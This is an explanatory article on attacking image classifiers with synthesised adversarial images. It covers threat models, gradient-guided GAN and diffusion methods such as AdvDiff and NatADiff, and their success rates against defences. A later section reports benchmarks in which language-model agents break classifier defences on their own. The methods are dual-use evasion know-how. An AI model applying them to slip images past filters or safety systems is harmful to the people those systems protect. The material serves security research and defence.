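# Security risks to image classifiers from adversarial images made without a source image

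## Image classifiers and attacks that need no source image

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, usually with a score for every label. Carmakers use classifiers to recognise road signs, hospitals to flag suspicious scans, and online platforms to find posts that break their rules. An adversarial example is an input designed to make such a model give a wrong answer. Attackers usually make one by slightly altering an existing image that the classifier labels correctly, known as the source image. In a source-free attack, the attacker instead synthesises new images with an image generator and selects one that people recognise as one thing but the classifier labels as another.

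### From pixels to label scores

A digital colour image is an array of numbers, three for each pixel. The 2025 lecture slides for CS231n, a Stanford course on computer vision, use the example of a 32 by 32 pixel image, which has 3,072 numbers. The classifier in the example turns these into ten scores, one for each label.

The simplest classifier computes a score for each label by multiplying every pixel value by a weight, adding the results, and then adding a constant called the bias. Each label has its own weights and bias. A slide by Dhruv Batra gives an example with three labels and an image of four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the bias is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4 + 1.1 = −96.8. The scores for "dog" and "ship" are 437.9 and 60.75, so the classifier's output is "dog", the label with the highest score.

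Practical classifiers are deep neural networks, which stack many layers of such sums with a simple non-linear operation between them. A last step, the softmax, converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) treats these numbers as the probability of each label given the image, and researchers usually report the highest as the classifier's confidence. This confidence is relative to the other labels on the list, because the softmax divides all of the probability among the listed labels even when the image shows none of them.

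### Gradients and small perturbations

A training program sets the network's weights. It runs labelled images through the network and computes a loss, a number that is large when the correct label gets a low probability. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone increased slightly. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection of images. ImageNet, the standard collection in this field, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

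An attacker can run the same calculation but take gradients with respect to the pixels instead of the weights, as Patterson notes in the slides *Adversarial Examples*. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) set out both problems in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the loss. A perturbation-based attack holds θ fixed and looks for a change δ to the image that maximises the loss, with δ confined to a permitted set. Most often, the limit is that no pixel value may change by more than a budget ε (epsilon) in either direction.

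The best-known recipe is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For an image x with correct label y and a loss J, the change is

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

The symbol ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign at each pixel indicates whether raising or lowering the value increases the loss, and the attacker shifts all pixels at once by ε in that direction. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version for an attacker who wants one particular wrong label. The attacker computes the loss for that label and shifts the pixels in the opposite direction to reduce it. In the standard demonstration, the classifier labels a photograph "panda" at 58% confidence before the attack and "gibbon" at 99% afterward. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007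 in that demonstration, which is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record and too small for people to see.

Tiny changes to individual pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. In a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε, each in the right direction, moves the score by ε·m·n. Even a tiny ε can therefore have a large effect when n is large, and a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same to apply to them. Random noise does not have this effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes roughly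 a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

One step of this kind is a crude attack. Mądry and colleagues recommend projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps and, after each, moves any pixel that has changed too much back into the allowed range. Both attacks are white-box, meaning that the attacker needs the classifier's weights to compute the gradient. In the black-box setting, the attacker cannot see inside the classifier and often relies on transfer, meaning that an image made against one classifier also works against another. Szegedy and colleagues had already observed transfer between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset.

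### Images from noise

An attacker without a source image needs a generator, a model that makes an image from random numbers and often a label or text prompt. The random numbers are called the latent code. Changing the code changes the image, so a generator for "stop sign" can produce any number of synthetic stop sign images.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. As Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) describe in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, the generator turns random noise into synthetic images, and the discriminator learns to tell real images from synthetic ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. "Adversarial" here refers to this contest, not to attacks on classifiers. Song and colleagues use a variant in which the generator also takes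 a label, so the user decides what the image should show.

Diffusion models are based on a process that adds noise to a real image until only noise is left (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025, *NatADiff*). A network learns to estimate the original image from the noisy version. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in many steps. The network could estimate the finished image in one step, but the result is typically worse. Collins and colleagues rate diffusion models above GANs for image quality, and recent source-free attacks mostly use diffusion models.

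Without a source image, the attacker also depends on the generator to make the image show the intended object. A photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign after an invisible change. For a new image, the only assurance is that a good generator, given the label "stop sign", will usually produce something that people call a stop sign. Song and colleagues searched a GAN's latent codes for images that people would still assign to the intended class but that the classifier gets wrong.

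### Two definitions

Song and colleagues define both kinds of adversarial example by comparing the classifier with a human judge. Let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives to an image x, and o(x) the label that people give it. The classifier returns a label for any image, but people can label only images that look legitimate to them. Let O be the set of those images, and T a set of test images within O.

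An image x in O is a *perturbation-based adversarial example* if there is a test image x′ in T such that

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x).

The image x lies within a small distance ε of the image x′. People and the classifier agree on the label for x′. People give x that same label, but the classifier gives it a different one. The distance can be the largest change to any single pixel value, the straight-line distance between the two images' lists of pixel values, or the number of pixels that differ.

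An image x in O is an *unrestricted adversarial example* if

o(x) ≠ f(x).

The second definition drops both the test image and the distance. The first set lies inside the second, because any x that meets the first definition is in O and satisfies o(x) ≠ f(x), which is all the second definition requires. The reverse does not hold, since an image can satisfy o(x) ≠ f(x) while lying far from every image in T. This matters to defenders because a proof that no change smaller than ε can alter the classifier's answer covers only images close to known ones. Song and colleagues got their images past classifiers that came with such proofs.

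They give the example of a stop sign. An attacker who works by perturbation puts stickers or graffiti on an existing sign, while an attacker without that restriction can make a new sign and swap it for the old one. The new sign can be smaller or use a different font, as long as drivers still recognize it as a stop sign and the classifier does not.

Several better-known attacks resemble source-free attacks. A sticker or patch adds marks to an existing object. Edits to a real photograph, such as rotating or recolouring it, can change every pixel by a large amount, but they still start from a source image. Tampering with the training data happens before the classifier is finished and corrupts its weights, whereas a source-free attack changes only the input.

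### Fooling images and natural errors

The central case is the manufactured stop sign, an image that people label correctly and the classifier does not. The literature often discusses it together with fooling images and ordinary photographs that a classifier gets wrong, but these three kinds of error raise different security questions.

A fooling image is one that a classifier labels as an object people do not see in it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) coined the name in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They bred such images with an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps a new one whenever it scores higher for some label than every image before it. In fewer than 50 generations, the algorithm produced images for each digit that look like television static but that a handwritten-digit classifier labeled as that digit with 99.99% confidence. Static worked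 less well on ImageNet, where it reached a median confidence of only 21.59% across the 1,000 classes after 20,000 generations. When they bred regular patterns instead, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Many of the patterns contain only a fragment of the object, such as red stitching on white for "baseball".

Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns the boundaries between classes but not how probable an image is. The region it assigns to "baseball" can then extend far beyond anything that looks like a photograph of one. Goodfellow and colleagues found that breeding images was hardly necessary. When they fed 10,000 samples of random noise into a digit classifier, it gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them.

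Nguyen and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which is to retrain the classifiers with an extra class for fooling images. It failed on digits, where the evolutionary algorithm still found new fooling images with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, the median confidence that the algorithm could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, perhaps because evolved patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits.

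Fooling images also need no source image, but the definition of an unrestricted adversarial example does not cover them as it stands. It applies only to images in O, which people can label, and static has no human label for the classifier's output to differ from. If "none of these" counts as a label, then static classified as "baseball" meets the definition, because o(x) is "none of these" and f(x) is "baseball". Song and colleagues gave their human labellers an "N/A" button for images that were not legitimate or fitted no class, but they counted images marked "N/A" as failed attacks.

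The remaining case is unmodified photographs that classifiers get wrong. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 such photographs, collected by downloading pictures from the web and discarding those that a common classifier, ResNet-50, labelled correctly. People label about 90% of the set correctly. A newly trained ResNet-50 labelled 2.17% correctly, compared with 90% or more of ordinary pictures of the same classes. Adversarial training, a standard defence that trains a classifier on perturbed images with their correct labels, did not help (1.68%).

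Classifiers fail partly because they rely on context. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers associate snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds, so the background can decide the label. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) followed this up with models that first locate the object, one of which reached 53.95% accuracy. A companion set, ImageNet-O, holds 2,000 photographs of things outside the label list, such as a Tyrannosaurus when the list has only Triceratops. People can identify what these photographs show, but the classifier has no correct label to choose, so the definition again needs a "none of these" option.

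The ImageNet-A photographs, by contrast, meet the definition of an unrestricted adversarial example without any adjustment. The definition requires that people and the classifier disagree, regardless of how the image was made or what anyone intended. Collins and colleagues go further and call natural errors the strongest class of such attacks, since there is no perturbation for a defence to remove. An attacker could in principle collect them. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded, 8,925, or about one in nine, remained after the ResNet-50 filter. But a collector is limited to the errors that turn up, while a generator lets an attacker choose both the object people will recognise and the wrong label the classifier should return.

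## What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Security engineers begin with a threat model, which describes what an expected attacker wants, what they know about the system, and what they can do to it. A classifier can resist one attacker and fail against another, so a claim of robustness means little without a threat model.

### Goals and constraints

An attacker may want to hide something, such as a spammer who needs a filter to label an advertisement as harmless. Another may want the classifier to detect something that is not there, such as a speed limit sign on a road without one. Others want to cause many errors, either to make the system useless or to overwhelm the people who check its output with false alarms. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls an attack targeted if it succeeds only with one particular wrong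 label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. By this definition, making the classifier detect a speed limit sign takes a targeted attack, while the spammer's attack is untargeted.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It divides attacks on classifiers and similar models into those that disrupt the service, those that make the model produce wrong output that suits the attacker, and those that leak private information. Fooling a deployed classifier with an image belongs to the second group and is called evasion. The taxonomy also lists six capabilities that an attacker may have: control over the training data, the training labels, the model, the source code or the test data, and query access (submitting inputs and seeing the results).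 A source-free attacker needs control over the test data and perhaps query access.

NIST's definitions don't fit these attacks perfectly, because an attacker who makes the whole image has no original to modify. NIST describes evasion as modifying a test sample so that the result resembles the original, and control over test data as the ability to add perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues instead start from what the attacker is free to submit, and their five cases allow new images.

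| Constraint on the attacker | Example | Would a newly generated image do? |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation: must start from a given image and change it invisibly | None found | No |
| Content-preserving perturbation: must start from a given image and keep its content | Pirated stream of a boxing match | No |
| Non-suspicious input: anything that looks real to a person | Disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards | Yes |
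| Content-constrained input: anything with a certain kind of content | Image spam | Yes |
| Unconstrained input: anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone protected by face recognition | Yes |

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker could fool only by changing an image invisibly, and found no convincing example. Most research on defences nevertheless assumed that attackers faced a similar limit. A generated image is no use to a pirate whose customers have paid to see a particular match, or to a harasser who wants to post pictures of a particular victim. But it does suit spammers, who already compose whole pictures to get advertisements past filters, so attacks without a source image are older than modern image generators.

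Whether the attacker or the defender moves first also matters. If the attacker settles on a fixed way of making images, the defender can collect samples and train a new classifier on them. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender loses this advantage when the attacker's method depends on the defender's model, because there is no fixed set of attack images to learn from. This is the case when an attacker tests generated images on the finished classifier and keeps the ones that work.

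### Knowledge, route of entry and budget

NIST adds a gray-box category, between white-box and black-box, for attackers with partial knowledge. Researchers use these terms loosely. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) quotes one paper whose black-box attacker has no surrogate data and another whose black-box attacker has trained models for the same task.

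An attacker's options depend on what they can learn from the classifier. With white-box access, the attacker can compute gradients and use them to steer the generator toward an error. If the classifier returns a score for each label, the attacker can see how close an image came to fooling it and improve on a near miss. If it returns only a label, the attacker learns only whether the image worked. Some systems return nothing useful, so the attacker has to guess or rely on images that fool a surrogate model also fooling the target.

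What an attacker can do also depends on how the image reaches the classifier. An attacker who can submit a file directly controls every pixel. An image captured by a camera has to work at different distances and angles, in changing light, and within the limits of the lens and sensor. An attacker who uploads an image to a platform controls the pixels at first, but the platform may run other checks before and after the classifier. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook's spam detector has four layers. The first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that need many queries, and few events reach the deep learning at the bottom. The final decision draws on several layers and is delayed, so an attacker learns little from any single attempt.

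An attacker's budget covers computing, queries, time and skill. Researchers mostly count queries. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of attacks that use diffusion models, records a query budget for each attack, along with the attacker's knowledge and the accessibility of the target. Queries can be a poor guide to effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences, and found that three gave a cost in money and none counted human labour.

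### What a source image gives the defender

In a perturbation-based attack, the source image helps the defender as well as the attacker. It provides a known true label, an original to compare with and measure changes from, and often a series of near-identical queries. An attacker who generates new images leaves the defender without the label or the original, though the series of queries may remain.

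A slightly altered photograph keeps its known label, but a person has to check what a generated image shows. Song and colleagues had five people label each image and took the majority vote. Among digit images that a certified classifier got wrong, the majority vote matched the intended digit for 88.8% of images overall, but for only 57.3% of those meant to show a 1. A defender who uses generated images for adversarial training has to have people check them in a similar way or accept that some labels will be wrong.

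Distance matters because adversarial training and certified defences protect only a region around known images. For the classifier in that experiment, the proof guaranteed that changing pixels by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could fool it on at most 5.8% of images, but this limit does not apply to images made from scratch. The defender cannot just choose a larger region, because a new image may be far from every known one, and a region large enough to include it would also include pictures of other things.

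Originals are useful to services that keep a library of known material. A video platform, for example, can compare a stream with the copyrighted broadcast, which is why pirates crop the picture or film a television screen. A newly generated image has no counterpart in the library, and an investigator who suspects manipulation has no earlier version to compare it with.

It is less clear whether working without a source image makes an attacker's queries harder to detect. A black-box attacker who alters one photograph step by step sends the classifier a long run of almost identical pictures, which a service can watch for. Independent draws from a generator leave no such pattern, provided that random latent codes give varied images, as Song and colleagues expect of a good generator. Their own attack, however, starts from one random latent code and adjusts it gradually, with a penalty on any number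 in the code that moves more than a small amount from its starting value. They added the penalty to make separate searches produce varied images, because without it every search for a given class might end at the same image. Within one search, though, the penalty keeps the images close to the first one.

Song and colleagues had full access to the classifiers, so no outside service was monitoring their queries. Someone who ran a similar search through a public service would probably send many similar images, which the service could still detect if it had a good measure of similarity. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting an image by one pixel is hard for people to see but counts as a large change under the usual pixel distances. The attacker could also easily avoid this detection by running the whole search on a surrogate model and sending only the final image.

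### Picking the best of many draws

Suppose that a classifier errs on 1% of the images that a generator makes. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one error in n draws is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ.

If a classifier gets 1% of generated images wrong, the chance of at least one error is 63% in 100 draws and 99% in 459. NatADiff, the diffusion method of Collins and colleagues, takes about 103 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card, so 100 images take just under three hours. A full day gives about 839 images, of which about eight would be errors. If the error rate were cut to 0.1%, a day's images would still have a 57% chance of including at least one error.

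Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure against an attacker who can choose the image. A figure of 99% describes performance on typical images, which the attacker will not send. The standard measure of robustness has a similar weakness. Gilmer and colleagues point out that it averages over randomly chosen starting images, but a real attacker who fails with one may be free to try another.

The calculation rests on several assumptions that favor the attacker. Draws from a single prompt may resemble each other. In the extreme case where 1% of prompts always produce errors and the others never do, 100 draws from one prompt are no better than one, and the attacker has to vary the prompt instead. Errors also count only if people read the image as intended, and classifiers may well err more often on malformed images. If people rejected half of the errors, the chance of a usable one in 100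 draws would fall from 63% to 39%. If the attacker needs a particular wrong label and one error in ten has it, 100 draws succeed about 10% of the time.

The attacker must also find out which of the 100 images fools the classifier. This requires either feedback from the classifier or a surrogate model that makes similar mistakes.

### Whether real attackers would bother

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers have easier options than adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients. A security company also gave them about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that its phishing detector could not classify with confidence. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used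 for decades.

The effort of making an adversarial image seems especially hard to justify for road signs. Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attacker can knock over a stop sign or put a bag over it, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) raises a similar objection about network intrusion detection. It states that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, and that outsiders can rarely see or query a detection system.

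*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) calculates when a robust model is worth using. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model and p the share of its inputs that are attacks. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and all errors are equally harmful, a robust model is worthwhile only if it gives up less than A × p in accuracy. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the limit is 0.95 percentage points, and the cost of training lowers it further. Robust models often lose more than that, so the paper advises most companies against building one.

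They accept that the answer changes when a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake. Under their assumptions, making attacks 100 times more harmful and 100 times rarer leaves the limit almost unchanged. The objection is therefore weaker for a system that can injure someone than for one that sorts photographs, unless a cheaper safeguard outside the classifier removes the danger.

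The lack of recorded incidents is also weak evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that attackers may be computing gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and they call for better forensic methods. A generated image that people read correctly would be particularly hard to trace because the classifier's error would look like an ordinary mistake in a log.

An attacker doesn't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best result. Generating images until one fools the classifier is just as simple. Apruzzese and colleagues began their work after hearing practitioners say that real attackers guess, and an image generator can produce guesses quickly.

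Attacks have also become cheaper to mount. On the poster for their paper, Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces "a diverse set of attacks with no obvious watermarks", not the optimisation. A generator supplies much of that diversity, although its images may carry traces of their own. In 2018, Song and colleagues had to train generators for their small digit and face datasets, but an attacker today can download a trained diffusion model and run it at home.

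Covering a stop sign with a bag is still easier than generating an adversarial image of one. Generated images are a more realistic threat where an attacker needs many different images that carry the same kind of content, as a spammer does, and where the system gives some feedback. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* reports a survey of 271 practitioners, which found that all six of the most studied types of attack apply to systems in use, but that researchers often assume more access than attackers would have.

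### AI agents that write attacks

Attacking a defended classifier used to take a lot of skill, and AI agents are reducing how much is needed. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences for image classifiers on their own. It includes 51 working implementations from research code and 24 tidier versions from a self-study course. The agent received the code, 1,000 images and a limit on how far it could change them, and had to alter the images so that the defended classifier got them wrong. An attack counted as a success if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level.

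Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 research defences, or 21%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the course exercises, breaking 18 of 24. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. In the version published later in 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and the best combination of agents broke 37%. Newer models are considerably better at programming, so these results probably understate what an attacker could do now.

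Two papers from 2026 suggest the same, though neither repeats the test. In *Claudini*, agents proposed an attack algorithm, ran it, studied the result and tried again without human help. The resulting algorithms beat more than 30 existing methods, but the targets were language models. *ARMOR* uses cooperating agents to combine and tune known image attacks, and describes this approach as largely unexplored.

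AutoAdvExBench measures attacks that perturb existing images with full access to the code, which is a different task from making new images and in one respect a harder one. To break a defence, the agent had to get the classifier running in a standard form, make it possible to compute gradients through it, and then turn those gradients into a working attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defences, but all three steps for only 11. An attacker who generates images and keeps the ones the classifier gets wrong needs only the first step, and not even that if they can query the classifier.

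## How a generator is made to produce images a classifier misreads

Generating images at random and keeping the ones the classifier misreads can take many draws, especially if the attacker needs a particular wrong label. An attacker who can compute gradients on the target classifier or a surrogate can instead steer the generator toward such images. Early methods adjusted the latent code of a GAN, while most current ones alter the denoising steps of a diffusion model.

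### Searching a GAN's latent code

Song and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2018. Suppose that the attacker wants a handwritten digit that people read as a 0 and the classifier reads as a 7. The attacker tells the generator g to draw a 0, picks a random latent code z⁰, and then changes the code z in small steps to reduce the loss

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂.

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much L₁ and L₂ count relative to L₀.

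L₀ measures how far the target classifier is from labeling the image a 7. It equals −log f(7 | g(z, 0)), where f(7 | ·) is the probability the classifier assigns to the label 7, and it falls to zero as that probability approaches one.

L₁ is the penalty, mentioned earlier, that keeps the code near its starting point. For a code of m numbers, each of which may move by up to ε at no cost, it is

L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0).

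L₂ discourages the generator from simply drawing a 7, which is the easiest way to make a classifier output 7. It equals −log c(0 | g(z, 0)), where c is a second classifier that Song and colleagues trained together with the generator, so it grows as c gives the image a lower probability of being a 0. This helps only if the two classifiers make different mistakes, because if c shared all of the target's mistakes, no image could make L₀ and L₂ small at once. Song and colleagues assume that the two are fairly independent but do not prove it.

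Small changes to the code can be enough to make the classifier misread the image, for much the same reason that small changes to pixels can. If the score is roughly linear in the code, the effects of many tiny changes add up.

Song and colleagues first tried the attack on two certified classifiers for handwritten digits. They made 1,000 misclassified images of each digit and counted only those that people read as the intended digit. The success rate was 88.8% against a classifier by Kolter and Wong and 86.6% against one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang. Against the Raghunathan classifier, the rate ranged from 48.3% for images of a 1 to 96.8% for images of an 8, although that classifier had been proven to misread at most 35% of images after small pixel changes. These results don't contradict either classifier's proof, because the proofs don't cover this kind of attack.

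A perturbation-based attack can also fool these classifiers if it is allowed to make larger pixel changes, but people spot the resulting images more easily than generated ones. Against the Raghunathan classifier, Song and colleagues had to allow changes of up to 0.31 to reach a success rate similar to that of the generated images. They then showed people an adversarial image next to a real one and asked which was synthetic. People picked out the perturbed image 92.9% of the time and the generated image 76.8% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the generated digits were harder to spot but still often recognizable as synthetic.

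Adversarial training offered little more protection. Here the attacker chose a wrong label for each image, and people again checked what the images showed.

| Adversarially trained classifier | Perturbation-based attack | Generated images | Generated images with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| House numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| Faces, labelled male or female | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

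The comparison with the perturbation-based attack is rough, because that attack could aim for any wrong label but could make only small pixel changes. For the last column, Song and colleagues tuned a small pixel perturbation together with the latent code. Adding the perturbation made the generator-based attack more successful on house numbers and less successful on faces, so most of that attack's strength comes from searching for a latent code.

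They chose these tasks partly because people can label digits and faces with little doubt. According to *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023), the approach is less reliable on ImageNet. A GAN learns to make images from random codes, and the search can push a code to values that were rare in training. The generator then tends to produce images that are distorted or actually show the wrong class.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

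A diffusion model removes noise in T steps, often 1,000, with the help of a network ε_θ that predicts the noise in a partly noisy image. The program proceeds as follows:

1. Draw x_T, an array of random numbers.
2. Run the network on the current image x_t to predict the noise in it.
3. Remove part of the predicted noise, and usually add a little fresh noise, to get x_{t−1}.
4. Go back to step 2 until the finished image x₀ is left.

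To control what the image shows, most programs run the network twice at each step, once with a label or text prompt y and once without. The difference between the two predictions,

v_y = ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε_θ(x_t),

captures what the label contributes. The program exaggerates it and uses ε_θ(x_t) + ω·v_y as its estimate of the noise. Collins and colleagues set ω to 7.5, for example.

Some versions take fewer steps and leave out the fresh noise, so the starting noise and the prompt fully determine the image. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. An attacker who uses a classifier's gradient has to compute it back through that decoder.

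### Adding the classifier's gradient

AdvDiff, the method of Dai and colleagues, leaves the diffusion model as it is and changes only how the program samples from it. After each ordinary denoising step, the attacker moves the image slightly toward the wrong label y_a:

x*_{t−1} = x_{t−1} + σ_t² · s · ∇ log p_f(y_a | x_{t−1}).

Here p_f(y_a | x_{t−1}) is the probability that the target classifier assigns to the wrong label, and its gradient is the direction that raises this probability fastest. The constant s sets how strongly the gradient shifts the image, and σ_t is the amount of fresh noise at that step. Dhariwal and Nichol had earlier used almost the same rule with the correct label to make a diffusion model draw what the user asked for. In AdvDiff the generator still receives the correct label, which steers the image toward "mushroom", for example, while the classifier's gradient steers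 it toward the wrong label.

The gradient is of little use early on, when the image is mostly noise and an ordinary classifier cannot recognise anything in it. Dai and colleagues therefore adjust the starting noise as well. Once an image x₀ is finished, they compute the gradient there and add it to the noise that the image came from:

x_T ← x_T + σ̄_T² · a · ∇ log p_f(y_a | x₀).

The constant a again sets the strength, and σ̄_T scales the change to the noise level at the start. The program then regenerates the image. It runs five such rounds on ImageNet and ten on handwritten digits, and keeps an image that the classifier mislabels.

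On handwritten digits, 88.6% of AdvDiff's images fooled an adversarially trained classifier, compared with 79.4% for the GAN search and 25.6% for projected gradient descent. The ImageNet results below are for images made to fool a ResNet-50. AutoAttack is a strong perturbation-based attack, and purification here means adding noise to the input and then removing it with a diffusion model.

| Attack | No defence | Purification | Adversarial training | Average over eight defences |
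|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 95.1% | 22.2% | 56.2% | 30.7% |
| GAN search | 96.8% | 40.1% | 81.5% | 33.9% |
| AdvDiff, one chosen wrong label | 99.8% | 41.6% | 92.4% | 36.8% |
| AdvDiff, any wrong label | 99.5% | 75.2% | 94.5% | 68.9% |

Targeted AdvDiff's average success rate is only six percentage points above AutoAttack's, and it varied widely by defence. AdvDiff succeeded 89.7% of the time against AdvProp, a classifier trained partly on adversarial examples, but only 15.8% of the time against a defence that reduces the number of colour levels. AutoAttack did slightly better against that defence and two others. For an attacker who needs a particular wrong label, starting without a source image therefore gave only a modest advantage against these defences.

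Untargeted AdvDiff is much stronger than the targeted form but makes worse pictures. A common measure of image quality, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score means they are closer. The diffusion model scored 12.3 without an attack, 16.2 under targeted AdvDiff and 22.8 under untargeted AdvDiff. All of these success rates count the classifier's errors, including any on images that people would also misread.

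AdvDiff took about nine seconds per image, slightly less than the GAN search and about a third as long as the next-fastest diffusion attack in the comparison.

### When guidance adds only a perturbation

Collins and colleagues found that this kind of guidance often changes the image very little. They generated pairs of images from the same starting noise, one with the classifier's gradient and one without, and each pair looked almost the same. The guided image was in effect an ordinary perturbation-based adversarial example built on a synthetic image.

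They suggest that a small perturbation is enough to meet both influences on the image. The diffusion model keeps moving the image toward things that look like photographs, while the classifier's gradient points toward the nearest image with the wrong label, which for an ordinary classifier is usually a tiny distance away. Nothing therefore pushes the generator to draw an unusual object or scene. Training a classifier on noisy images removes many of these nearby errors, so its gradient is less likely to lead to such small perturbations.

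Their tests against simple image transformations fit this explanation. They averaged the classifier's answers over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each image, which disrupts small perturbations. With random wrong labels, the success rate against ResNet-50 fell from 99.6% to 35.2% for plain guidance and from 99.4% to 14.5% for projected gradient descent. The rate for their own method, NatADiff, fell only from 96.9% to 85.7%.

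In *VENOM*, Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025) ran AdvDiff on Stable Diffusion and compared its output with unguided images made from the same noise. The average structural similarity was 0.85, where 1 means the images are identical. Some of AdvDiff's images were also strongly distorted, so guidance can fail by changing an image too much as well as too little.

An attacker whose images turn out this way still needs no source image, and the defender still has no original to compare them with. But the misclassification is almost as fragile as one caused by an ordinary perturbation, and a defence that removes small changes can often undo it.

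### Steering toward the overlap of two classes

Classifiers rely on context, so a snowbank beside a school bus can make one label the image "snowplough". In NatADiff, Collins and colleagues try to use this reliance by guiding the generator toward images that combine features of the true class and the wrong one.

Suppose that the image should show a tiger and the wrong label is "toilet paper". At each step the program runs the diffusion model with the prompt "tiger" and again with the prompt "toilet paper and tiger". Let v_both be the contribution of the combined prompt, calculated in the same way as v_y. The noise estimate becomes

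ε_θ(x_t) + (1 − μ)·ω·v_y + μ·ρ·v_both,

to which the program adds the classifier's gradient. The constant ρ does for the combined prompt what ω does for the single one, and μ sets the balance between them. At μ = 0 the combined prompt has no effect. Collins and colleagues chose μ = 0.2, which lets in a little of the wrong class without, they hope, changing what people see.

NatADiff also computes the gradient differently. It estimates the finished image, since the classifier cannot classify a noisy one, and makes several transformed copies of the estimate. It averages the classifier's raw scores over the copies before taking the gradient. A tiny perturbation that works on one copy tends to fail on the others, so the averaged gradient favours larger, visible features. With random wrong labels, these transformations raised the average success rate across nine classifiers from 48.7% to 56.8%.

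This interference can spoil the image, so the program repeats part of the denoising to give the diffusion model a chance to repair the damage. Between steps 800 and 500 of 1,000, it adds noise back after a denoising step and repeats the step, for five passes in all. If the finished image still does not fool the surrogate, the program starts over with a stronger gradient, up to five times.

An attacker who will accept any wrong label can let the program choose an easy target. NatADiff picks the class whose name is closest in meaning to that of the true class, according to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. This raises the success rate, but Collins and colleagues concede that it can produce trivial errors, such as confusing two similar breeds of dog.

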